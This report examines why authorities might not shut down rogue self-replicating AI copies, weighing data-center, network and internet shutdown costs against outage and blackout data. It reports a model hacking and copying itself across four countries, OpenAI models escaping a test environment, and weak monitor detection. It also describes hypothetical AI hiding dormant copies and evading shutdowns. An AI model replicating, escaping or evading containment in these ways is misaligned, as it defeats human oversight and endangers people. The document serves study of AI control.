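# Why governments and firms might not shut down rogue AI copies: collateral cost, jurisdiction and political will

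## What it means to recall AI copies, and why it might be refused

An AI model is a set of files that anyone who has them can run on a suitable computer. A *rogue AI copy* is a running instance of an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any lawful operator. Researchers disagree about whether governments and companies could remove such copies once they had spread over many computers. On one view, removal is possible in principle but would not happen, because it would cause too much damage, reach too few countries and require too many reluctant parties to act together.

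*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale test of an AI model copying itself across borders. On a rented machine in Canada, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The model broke into a second machine in the United States, installed a working copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. The researchers had left an easy weakness in each of the three target machines. They had also set up all four machines themselves, so they could easily end the test.

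Suppose instead that strangers rent the machines from hosting companies and do not know what is running on them. A government official has a list of four addresses, which may be incomplete. The official can ask each host for a *takedown* (the removal of a server, site or network from service, by its host or by order of an authority). The official can also ask for whole data centers to be shut down in case the list is missing some addresses, ask network operators to block traffic, or wait for better information.

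The official could be aiming for containment or eradication. *Containment* means stopping the copies from spreading or acting, without necessarily deleting them. If the Finnish host pulls out the network cable, its copy can keep computing, but it can no longer break into another machine or send anything out. *Eradication* means removing the copies so that they do not return when containment ends. To do that, the host has to wipe the disk, close the weakness that let the copy in, and search for files saved elsewhere.

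Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, takes this sequence from ordinary computer-security practice and prefers the term "threat neutralization" for the later step. He warns that if responders lift containment before finishing that step, they have to start over. A capable system might also have hidden dormant copies of itself on other people's devices before it was contained.

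*Recall* is the wider aim of stopping all the copies, or enough of them that the rest no longer pose a serious threat. How many is enough depends on what the remaining copies can do. Suppose the official gets the Canadian, American and Finnish machines switched off but the Indian one keeps running. The recall has succeeded for most purposes if that last copy finds nothing else to break into. But if it finds new machines, the copies could soon recover. Each replication in the test campaign took 30 to 60 minutes, so a population that doubled at that pace would be back to four within two hours. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips, but they did not test that stage.

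Recall also doesn't require deleting every copy of the model. Nobody could do that with a model that is free to download, and even with a secret one, deletion would be hard to prove. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls the verifiable deletion of a model's files an unsolved problem.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the parts of a complete replica: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the application code and the software environment in which they run. These files do nothing until someone or something runs them, which requires specialized chips, electricity and someone to pay the bill. A copy also needs a network connection to affect anything beyond its own machine. The model in the four-country test ran on one data-center chip that rented for one to two dollars an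 hour. A larger model from the same family needed two newer chips, at five to eight dollars an hour.

Because of these needs, a host, a power company, a network operator or whoever pays the bills can stop the copy. But other people use the same data centers, cables and power lines. A shutdown's *collateral cost* is the harm it does to people and services that have nothing to do with the copies.

### Impossible, too costly, or refused

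Writers who are pessimistic about recalling AI copies do not always make clear which of three views they hold. Recall might be impossible, it might be possible only with very large sacrifices, or it might require bearable sacrifices that the people in charge would refuse to make.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to calling recall impossible, arguing that once an AI system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective and the loss of human control could be permanent. Air and colleagues are a little more cautious. They write that a spreading population of agents would have "no single off switch" and that no one could *easily* shut it down, so it might still be possible with difficulty. Barnett distinguishes outcomes that are "effectively impossible" to prevent from those that governments could still prevent "at great economic, political, or social cost". He is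 writing about restraining AI development in general, but the same distinction applies to recall.

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), a September report for the Associated Press, includes a pessimistic view from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. "They can't unplug you," he said, describing a system that has arranged to run on hardware its developer does not control. The interview followed a summer in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

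Aguirre's reasons support a weaker claim than the impossibility his words suggest. He argued that either the system pays for its own computing or the people paying for it do not know it is there. In both cases, the developer can no longer shut the copy down, but the hosting company can. The copy keeps running because the host has no reason to act or does not know that it should. Once someone tells the host, the host decides whether the copy keeps running.

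The standard definition of loss of control does not treat a decision not to shut AI systems down as a separate case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, defines *loss of control* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, according to the report. Some consider it implausible, while others take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously. The previous year's edition, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes it, described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A government that knows exactly which data centers to switch off but refuses to do so has a clear path, so its situation might not count as loss of control under the older wording. It does count under the newer wording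 if regaining control would be "extremely costly".

Refusing to recall the copies falls between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Governments have little reason to refuse a recall that has few downsides. While a refusal lasts, it has the same effect as impossibility, but people can change their minds. Barnett rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse, but he lists a lack of deterrence and enforcement as reversible, and he traces that lack partly to leaders' unwillingness to commit to extreme action. If a refusal lasts so long that the copies spread beyond anyone's power to remove them, recall becomes impossible. On a scale from the research group Apollo, reported in *Signals in the Noise*, this would be a shift from "bounded" loss of control, which is hard but not impossible to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

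Who refuses also matters. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If an Indian host declined to act, the Indian authorities would have a choice about whether to intervene, while an official in another country with a list of the copies would face an obstacle. To that official, the refusal would look much like impossibility, short of sanctions or force. Chin and colleagues also divide control into sensing, deciding and intervening, and they count paralysis in deciding and intervention at the wrong moment among the ways it fails. A refused recall is a failure of this kind, because the authorities know where the copies are and have the means to stop them, but the order comes late or not at all.

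### The argument for refusal

Put as an argument, the case that recall would not happen runs as follows.

1. Nobody can stop the copies without disabling things that other people depend on.
2. Some copies sit where the authority that is acting cannot reach.
3. Recall fails unless nearly everyone acts at nearly the same time.
4. Those who decide will judge the cost too high until it is too late.

Therefore recall will not happen in time.

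Shutting down the copies could disrupt ordinary services for two reasons. Those services may share machines, cables or power with the copies so closely that nobody can cut off one without the other. Or the authorities may not know precisely where the copies are, and so have to switch off more than necessary. Neither applies in the four-machine case, because each host can disconnect one server and affect only that server's customer. That changes if the list of addresses is wrong or runs to many thousands. Gruetzemacher expects that responders may well have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, because they may not be able to tell which parts a rogue system depends on. His classes of containment range from isolating a single system to shutting off the power supply.

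Copies can stay out of reach only if there are *havens*, hosts or territories where copies keep running because those in charge cannot or will not stop them. A haven might be a *bulletproof host*, a hosting company that knowingly ignores or obstructs complaints and takedown requests. It might also be a *noncooperating state*, which for whatever reason does not act on another state's request to shut down computers on its territory. A haven also needs enough of the right hardware to run a model worth worrying about.

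John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University whom Ortutay also interviewed, thinks the whole idea fails on this last condition. He called it "completely unrealistic" that a model shut down in one place would pop up in Russia, because today's leading models need massive data centers and few places could host them. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Air and colleagues had published a practical demonstration four months earlier, though only with small models and weakly defended targets. Barnett's figures also weaken the point about data centers, since training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Thickstun's objection now depends on how many such clusters are in places that would shelter a rogue copy.

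Whether everyone must act at once depends on how quickly copies spread compared with how quickly they are removed. The population grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Below that rate the population shrinks, and hosts can remove copies at their own pace without large-scale coordination. Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per replication with the median of ten days that companies take to notice an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. At those speeds copying far outpaces removal, but only while the copies keep finding suitable machines to enter.

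*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "rogue replication" as a population of agents that keeps running after its task ends, without anyone's authorization. It argues that no party could enforce a shutdown in open networks because none has the standing to bring the others together.

The premise about delay requires the most assumptions. There must be a point at which removing the copies goes from expensive to impossible, and decision-makers must miss it because of the cost of acting. Barnett gives some reason to expect them to miss it: the developments he studies have no clear points of no return, and governments may recognize one only after they have passed it.

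Gruetzemacher offers a reason to hesitate by proposing that drastic containment becomes justified when the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage the containment would do. The rule is sensible, but a government that applied it only to harm already done, and ignored harm still to come, would not act until the copies had caused a catastrophe. He also doubts that leaders would order the harshest measures unless their societies had first prepared to withstand them. This is a judgment about incentives, not based on any observed case.

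Rehearsals are the nearest thing to a real case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organization RAND. Players formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The listed premises about reach and simultaneous action, if read strictly, don't fit an argument about refusal. If some copies are permanently out of reach and a recall that misses them must fail, then recall is impossible, however leaders weigh the consequences. An argument about refusal needs a weaker reading, under which pressure or force could give access to copies in a haven and hard bargaining could bring in the other parties. Both obstacles then add to the burden that leaders must decide whether to accept.

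Each premise also needs its own support, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for every account of AI catastrophe. For example, a ruinous cloud outage can show that shutdowns are expensive without showing that a frightened government would be unwilling to order one.

Developers have lately given self-copying less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a capability that called for safeguards, but that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it and Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger protections. If recall is impossible, self-copying by a dangerous system is a point of no return, and every safeguard has to work before the first copy gets out. If governments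 could recall the copies but would refuse to, the point of no return comes later, and their preparations can change when it comes.

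## The damage done by shutting down data centers

The argument that governments and firms might refuse to shut down rogue AI copies starts from the premise that nobody can do so without disabling things other people depend on. For data centers, whether that is true depends mostly on how much equipment responders have to switch off, which depends on how precisely they can locate the copies.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes an easy case and a hard one. In the easy case, investigators trace the copies to a few data centers, perhaps through their network addresses, and shutting those down is then fairly simple technically. In the hard case, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding them may be effectively impossible. In a middle case, officials know which cloud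 company or which city hosts the copies but not which machines. They can wait for better information or switch off the whole facility, which would also cut off service to everyone else who uses it.

### From one program to one building

The smallest shutdown stops a single running program. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. If the operator picks the right agent, only the person who wanted its work done loses anything. No such product would control a rogue copy on a stranger's machine, so the hosting company would have to end the process or suspend the customer's account.

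Suspending an account doesn't harm bystanders if the copy rented the machine under a false name. But the copy may be hiding in a legitimate customer's account, as Aguirre suggested. If that customer is a clinic, suspending the account might also shut down its booking system. If the host had a few hours, it could call the clinic and separate the copy from the booking system.

Switching off a physical server affects more people, because cloud companies divide servers into virtual machines and rent them to different customers. All of those customers lose their machines at once. Most can start again on another server if their data is stored elsewhere. That storage is usually shared too, so disconnecting a storage system can stop programs on many servers that the copy never used.

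The next step up is shutting down a whole data center. Large cloud companies group their data centers into regions, and divide each region into *availability zones*, separate sites that can take over from one another. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Fortune (2026) that Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data center is "relatively unimportant to its operations". The loss matters more to customers who keep everything in one zone. In May 2026 a cooling failure at an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia interrupted virtual machines and the network disks that hold their data. Amazon restored power after several hours, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

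A more serious case followed in October, when a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three zones in London. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the outage disrupted banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses, including HSBC and Royal Mail, for about six hours. So even shutting down one building can disrupt essential services. Most single-site failures are far smaller. In an Uptime Institute survey that Haranas cites, 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000.

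The less damaging options therefore work only if somebody knows which program, account or machine to stop, and current monitoring often misses the target. Anthropic tested its AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitors reliably caught only eight. A shutdown can also hit the wrong target. In February 2026 the network company Cloudflare ran an automatic cleanup to remove unused address ranges, but the program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every range. It withdrew about 1,100 ranges, roughly a quarter of the ranges of that type that Cloudflare managed for customers, before engineers reversed the change.

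### Why the cost jumps after the first building

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures, such as closer monitoring or isolating one system, disrupt at most a single data center. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure that society relies on, such as by shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of power and production, which he expects would affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

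He argues that the move from Class 0 to Class 1 is a jump, and calls the likely increase "significantly discontinuous". An incident too big for one data center probably involves many copies or many cooperating agents, so responders are unlikely to need to restrict only two or three sites. This argument concerns the number of sites and depends on responders having to restrict whole sites. With a reliable list of addresses, hosts could stop copies at many sites one server at a time, so the jump comes when the list is missing or too long to trust.

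The damage can also jump when a second building is turned off, because the second may be the backup for the first. In early March 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates region and impaired a zone in Bahrain. Customers who had paid for a backup in a second zone lost both. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon's design can survive the failure of one zone but not a coordinated attack on several sites in a region.

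Three large Emirati banks reported outages, as did payment companies and Careem, an app for rides and food delivery. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* reports that damage from the strikes was still disrupting Amazon's services in the region in the second quarter of the year. A deliberate shutdown would leave the buildings intact, so the Gulf case is a better guide to who would lose service than to how long an outage would last.

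The damage also depends on which region is shut down. Fortune described the Gulf disruption as localized and limited compared with earlier software failures at Amazon that spread around the world. Shutting down Amazon's Northern Virginia region could affect more users elsewhere, because many of Amazon's global services rely on it to check logins and manage accounts.

The effects of a government switching off all of a country's data centers can only be inferred. Customers could not switch to another region within the country, and some could not legally use one abroad. Christian notes that banks, hospitals and public agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside national borders. After the strikes, those customers had to wait. Gruetzemacher writes that supply chains now depend so heavily on digital systems that a national disruption lasting days could cause severe shortages. Even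 so, he ranks data centers as the least damaging of five kinds of infrastructure to shut down, and electric power as the most damaging.

### What large outages have cost

Accidents provide the best evidence about cost. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The disruption lasted for days, grounding planes and closing businesses (Gorelick, 2024). Parametrix (2024), a company that sells insurance against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of them suffered losses. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion and banks $1.1 billion, while the average affected airline lost $143 million. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of the losses.

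The CrowdStrike failure is an imperfect model for a data-center shutdown because it also disabled computers on companies' own premises. Industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover than cloud-based ones. Parametrix advised insurers not to model future cloud failures on this event alone.

The Amazon outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, is a closer comparison. It began with a single database service in Northern Virginia and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, traces it to two automatic programs that were updating the same address records. One had fallen behind and replaced a new version with an old one, which the other then deleted as out of date. This left the database with no address, so nothing could connect to it.

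Other Amazon services kept their own records in that database. Without it, the service that tracked physical servers gradually lost contact with them, so customers could not start new virtual machines. Engineers restored the database's address by 2:25 a.m., but by then the tracking service had a backlog too large for it to catch up. Then a system that checks the health of machines began removing healthy ones from service. People who phoned call centers that ran on Amazon's software heard busy tones or silence. Some customers elsewhere in the world could not query their data because a login check went through Virginia.

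Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that the outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million. About 30 percent of the more than 7,000 online service providers that Parametrix monitors had some disruption. Venmo, Zoom, Lyft and McDonald's were among the companies affected. CyberCube, another analytics firm, estimated that the outage affected over 70,000 organizations, according to Actuarial Review.

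Insurers paid for little of this. CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported that the likely figure was about $40 million. Most policies pay only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, according to Parametrix, so most of the affected companies would receive nothing. A shutdown of several days would last well beyond that waiting period. The insured losses from a short outage are therefore a poor guide to its total cost, and an even worse guide to the cost of a long one.

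A larger outage followed in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, document and messaging services failed for more than 24 hours. Haranas lists police departments, schools and governments among those affected, and traces the failure to a network upgrade and a hidden software bug. Howard (2026) reported in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* that estimates of the insured loss ranged from $100 million to $700 million. CyberCube thought the loss would most likely be under $100 million and set a cautious upper limit of $350 million, according to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*.

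The wider economic damage was many times greater. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that this and other recent outages cost the United States more than $6 billion. That total also includes failures that disrupted air travel and banking, so it is not for Microsoft alone.

### A three-day regional shutdown

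None of these estimates covers a cloud region deliberately shut down for days, but the Amazon figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose authorities shut down the whole Northern Virginia region for 72 hours because they know a dangerous population of copies is somewhere inside it.

Parametrix divides the 2025 outage into a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes and a patchier phase of 7.5 hours, about 10.1 hours in all. Spreading the loss of $500 million to $650 million evenly over that time gives $50 million to $64 million an hour. At that rate, the loss over 72 hours would be $3.6 billion to $4.6 billion.

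This estimate is probably too low. In the second phase, customers mainly had trouble starting new machines, and Amazon says that virtual machines already running stayed healthy throughout. A real shutdown would stop those too. Assigning the entire loss to the severe phase gives a higher estimate of $192 million to $250 million an hour, or $13.8 billion to $18 billion over three days. This wrongly assumes that the second phase cost nothing, when it hit transport and trading companies during their busy morning hours. However, the severe phase fell overnight in the United States, when an hour of downtime costs less than at midday.

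Both calculations assume that the loss grows in proportion to time. It could grow more slowly if customers move to other regions or postpone their purchases, or faster if companies run out of stock or cash. The figures also leave out companies outside the United States and harms that have no obvious price, such as delayed medical treatment.

Shutting down Amazon's Northern Virginia region would cost several billion dollars, perhaps close to twenty billion. The US economy produces more than $80 billion of output a day, so a government that believed the threat was grave could afford the shutdown. An official with weak evidence would still hesitate to order it. Northern Virginia is Amazon's largest region, and shutting down most others would cost less.

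Companies already tolerate a lot of downtime. Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* (2026) reports 175.3 hours of critical cloud failures in 2025, down from 244.8 the year before. A three-day shutdown would equal about two-fifths of the 2025 total, but it would be continuous and concentrated in one place.

The three days are an assumption. Responders would have to keep the region off until they had removed the threat, so nobody could promise an end date. Restarting would also take time. In 2025 Amazon's database was unreachable for less than three hours, but the region needed almost twelve more to recover, partly because one of its management systems had no established recovery procedure. Restarting an entire region from nothing would be harder.

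### What a planned shutdown could spare

Authorities can choose what to switch off and when, so a planned shutdown could do much less damage than an unexpected outage. In the CrowdStrike outage, healthcare and banking bore 57 percent of the direct loss to large US companies, although they earn only 20 percent of those companies' revenue. Keeping both sectors running would have avoided more than half of that loss.

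Some customers can also move to other data centers quickly. EnterpriseAM reported that Careem, the trading app Sarwa and several other services came back within days of the Gulf strikes by moving to Amazon facilities elsewhere. EnterpriseAM had moved its own site too, restoring some missing data by hand. But Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down at the time of the report. Salesforce, a much larger company that must follow rules about where data is stored, needed nearly four weeks to move its users' data to Sweden, according to IncidentHub.

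Customers who get advance warning can move their systems to another region, but a copy hidden in those systems might move with them, or use the notice period to leave by itself. A copy could also survive in anything that responders exempt from the shutdown. If a hospital's records have to stay online, so do the database, the login system and the network equipment behind them, and someone has to check all of these for copies.

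Backup plans can also fail for reasons nobody foresaw. During the 2025 outage, Amazon's support site switched to another region as intended, but customers still could not open support cases because a separate system that supplied account information was returning bad data. Planning would still reduce the collateral damage from a regional shutdown, probably by a lot. It would help most if companies had practiced running without the region, and least if the shutdown order came with an hour's notice.

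### Switching off only the AI hardware

A narrower shutdown would turn off only the machines with specialized AI chips, which a capable AI copy needs. Payroll systems and most websites could keep running on ordinary servers. Thickstun told Ortutay that few places could host a leading model. If that is right, responders would have few facilities to shut down, and many of those would do little besides AI work.

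AI machines are only partly separate from ordinary servers. Cloud companies offer both in the same regions, where they may share power, cooling and management systems. Air and colleagues also showed that a copy of a smaller model can run on a single chip, so more machines could host a copy as small models improve. Still, an operator that can cut power to the AI machines alone can avoid most of the losses in the three-day example, because those losses came from databases, logins and general-purpose computing.

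Shutting down AI hardware would also cause collateral damage, however, because people and businesses rely on AI services. Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes a series of failures of Anthropic's Claude in August and a failure of Google's Gemini. Microsoft's AI assistant was also among the services that went down in November. The list shows that customers now notice when AI services fail, but it includes no estimate of the financial loss. The November outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that AI companies depend on ordinary cloud services. The dependence that matters for an AI-only shutdown is the reverse, where ordinary services stop working because they cannot reach a model.

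The people trying to find the copies may depend on AI themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI systems to watch for dangerous behavior by other AI systems. If the authorities switched off a company's AI hardware, including the hardware running those monitoring systems, its security staff would lose one of their main tools during the search.

Growing dependence on AI could also make a shutdown more damaging with each year of delay. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which people rely on AI in one sector after another and gradually forget how to do the work themselves. In one of his examples, they end up unable to agree to switch the systems off. A company that uses AI to draft letters can go back to typing them during a three-day shutdown, but one that no longer employs anyone who understands its accounts cannot recover that knowledge in time. Estimates based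 on the outages of 2024 or 2025 would not include its losses.

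## The damage done by cutting networks

Authorities could also leave the machines running and cut the connections between them. This could work even when nobody knows which data centers hold the copies, because the copies need a connection to spread. Cuts range from a host unplugging one server to a shutdown of the entire internet. Gruetzemacher ranks networks just above data centers in the damage a shutdown would do.

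In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, asked whether the United States could carry out the largest network cut quickly and alone. In an interview for Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved.

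His paper covers only the extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the US government and the lives of many people. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center. His doubts about a global shutdown therefore don't apply to a host that disconnects one machine.

### Whether anyone could shut down the whole internet

The internet consists of many separate networks, run by companies, universities and governments. Each network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass the information on. Data follows these announcements from one network to the next, a process called *routing*. The *Tier 1 providers* at the center are companies that own lines in many countries and carry one another's traffic for free. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become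 unreachable.

To do this, the US government would need to control nearly all the Tier 1 providers at the same time. No official list of them exists, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. If the government compelled only the American ones, it might cut the United States off while copies elsewhere kept spreading. Automatic monitoring would also detect such a large change and might reverse it. Five regional registries issue certificates that networks can use to check routes. The registries' cooperation could partly replace that of the providers, but too few networks use the system for this to work well today.

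Some traffic would continue over smaller networks and private links. Vermeer doubts that losing the main routes would stop a highly capable AI. It might set up new routes through machines it controlled, which would be much harder for a hospital to do.

The *domain name system* is the internet's directory. It turns a name that a person types, such as a bank's web address, into the number of a machine. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine are based in the United States, and the other three are in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). Vermeer thinks shutting down the root servers might be the easier option, because so few parties would have to agree. But the operators would have to switch off nearly 2,000 machines, because each root server has copies in many places.

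The effect would be delayed because other servers keep their own copies of the directory. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. At the pace Air and colleagues measured, the AI copies could complete 24 to 48 rounds of copying in a day if they kept finding suitable machines.

Copies may not need the directory. A copy that has stored the numeric addresses of the machines it uses can still connect to them. Few people know the numeric address of their bank's website, and ordinary software also relies on names. The Amazon outage of October 2025 began when a single database lost its entry in the directory. Shutting down the root servers would therefore badly harm people and businesses but might barely hinder a capable copy.

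The remaining method is to cut connections physically, which would be harder to get around because an AI cannot use software to plug a cable back in. The connections run through *internet exchange points*, which are sites where networks plug into one another, and undersea cables, which carry over 99 percent of the traffic between continents. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Closing all the exchange points would take near-unanimous agreement among governments, and thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

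A partial cut would need fewer people. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important cable groups would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Those exchange points are in several countries, including Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, so the United States would still need help from other governments or from the companies that own the sites. Connections within countries, satellite links and the private cables of large internet companies would survive. He expects traffic would slow but not stop even without any exchange points.

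Slower traffic could still hold the copies back, because a model is a large file. The model in the four-country test has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection of one gigabit per second can move that in about seven minutes, but one of ten megabits per second needs 12 hours. Hosts that removed copies faster than new ones could be transferred could shrink the population. However, a copy of a freely available model could fetch the files from somewhere closer, and instructions between copies are short enough to send over almost any connection.

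### Containment without eradication

Vermeer concludes that all three methods could contain the copies but would not eradicate them. Every infected machine would still have its copy, and people would have to remove the copies without the internet, which they normally use to share lists of addresses, send takedown requests and distribute software fixes. The official with four addresses would have to telephone the hosts, and many phone calls now travel over the internet too.

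Reconnecting too early could also revive dormant copies. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that divides its files among many household devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news and reassemble the system when the authorities are reported to be lifting the restrictions. The authorities could avoid this by leaving the network off indefinitely or replacing the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the AI's damage was already close to existential.

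Vermeer also considers AI tools that would track down the copies and delete them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but he calls them highly speculative and warns that people could lose control of the tools too. He suggests using them before a network shutdown, which makes sense because the tools need connections to reach the copies.

Vermeer's most destructive option is to attack the hardware by detonating nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines. He estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

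Nobody knows how much equipment the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations would disable. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulse could badly damage the power grid, leaving people without the electricity and communications they need to fight any surviving copies. The detonations would also look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If the authorities know where the copies are, cutting the power there would do less harm.

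### Estimating the cost of a shutdown

Nobody has shut down the global internet, so the evidence about cost comes from shutdowns that governments imposed on their own populations. Many of the published figures come from the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, which NetBlocks, a London-based group that monitors internet access, built on methods from the Brookings Institution and from CIPESA, an African research organization. The tool combines a country's economic output with indicators of its digital economy, and NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates".

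Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* points out that the Brookings method leaves out lost tax revenue and lower productivity and relied on 2014 data. NetBlocks updated its tool in 2021 to use 2020 data.

The tool also seems to assign the same loss to every day of a shutdown. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* cites a NetBlocks figure of more than $37 million a day for Iran in January 2026. For the 88-day shutdown that followed, Independent Persian reported a NetBlocks total of $3.287 billion, which is the same daily rate. Actual losses could change as a shutdown continues, since a company might find a workaround in the second week or go bankrupt in the tenth.

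Top10VPN, a website that reviews virtual private networks, which people use to get around blocks, publishes annual totals for the cost of government internet shutdowns. The total in its *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026) is 156 percent higher than the $7.69 billion for 2024. The record is still $24.61 billion in 2022, of which Russia accounted for $21.59 billion.

These totals include blocks on individual platforms as well as complete shutdowns. Russia's bans on social media drove the 2022 peak, and Top10VPN eventually drops such blocks from its count because it assumes users have moved elsewhere. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the cost of disconnecting a country. They may also share the weaknesses of the NetBlocks tool. Fox News reported that a Top10VPN researcher used that tool to estimate Iran's losses in January.

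Deloitte used a simpler rule in *The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity* (2016), a study for Facebook. It estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants, and a moderately connected one $6.6 million. The rule applies the same figures to very different economies, and those figures are now ten years old.

*Internet Shutdowns*, by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, put the worldwide loss from shutdowns much lower, at about $83 million over the 12 months to January 2026. That is less than half a percent of Top10VPN's total for 2025. The Internet Society and Top10VPN may count different events, but the gap is so wide that neither figure can be more than a rough guess. In a paper on its own statistical method, the Internet Society (2025) acknowledges that the Brookings and CIPESA methods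 have disadvantages.

The organizations behind the higher figures also have a reason to want shutdowns to look expensive. At the launch of its tool, NetBlocks said it hoped to make governments "think twice", and Top10VPN says it strongly opposes internet censorship.

### Iran's blackouts of 2026

Iran's government cut the country's internet access twice in 2026. The first blackout began on January 8, during nationwide protests, and lasted about 20 days, according to NIAC (2026), an Iranian American advocacy group. Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* reports that connectivity had recovered to only about half its earlier level when the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. The government then cut access again and began to restore it on May 26.

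NetBlocks found that Iran was almost entirely cut off from the global internet for 2,093 hours and called this the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. RFE/RL reported that traffic across the border stayed below 1 percent of its earlier average for nearly the whole period. On the day service returned, traffic reached only 40 percent of its highest level that year, according to Cloudflare (2026).

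Several estimates put the loss from Iran's internet shutdown at close to $40 million a day. The economist Hassan Mansur told DW that official Iranian figures gave $37.7 million. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that the fact-checking project Factnameh reached about $40 million by multiplying Iran's daily output of $1.016 billion by the digital economy's 4 percent share. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) cites a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce who estimated $30 million to $40 million, with indirect losses probably twice as large.

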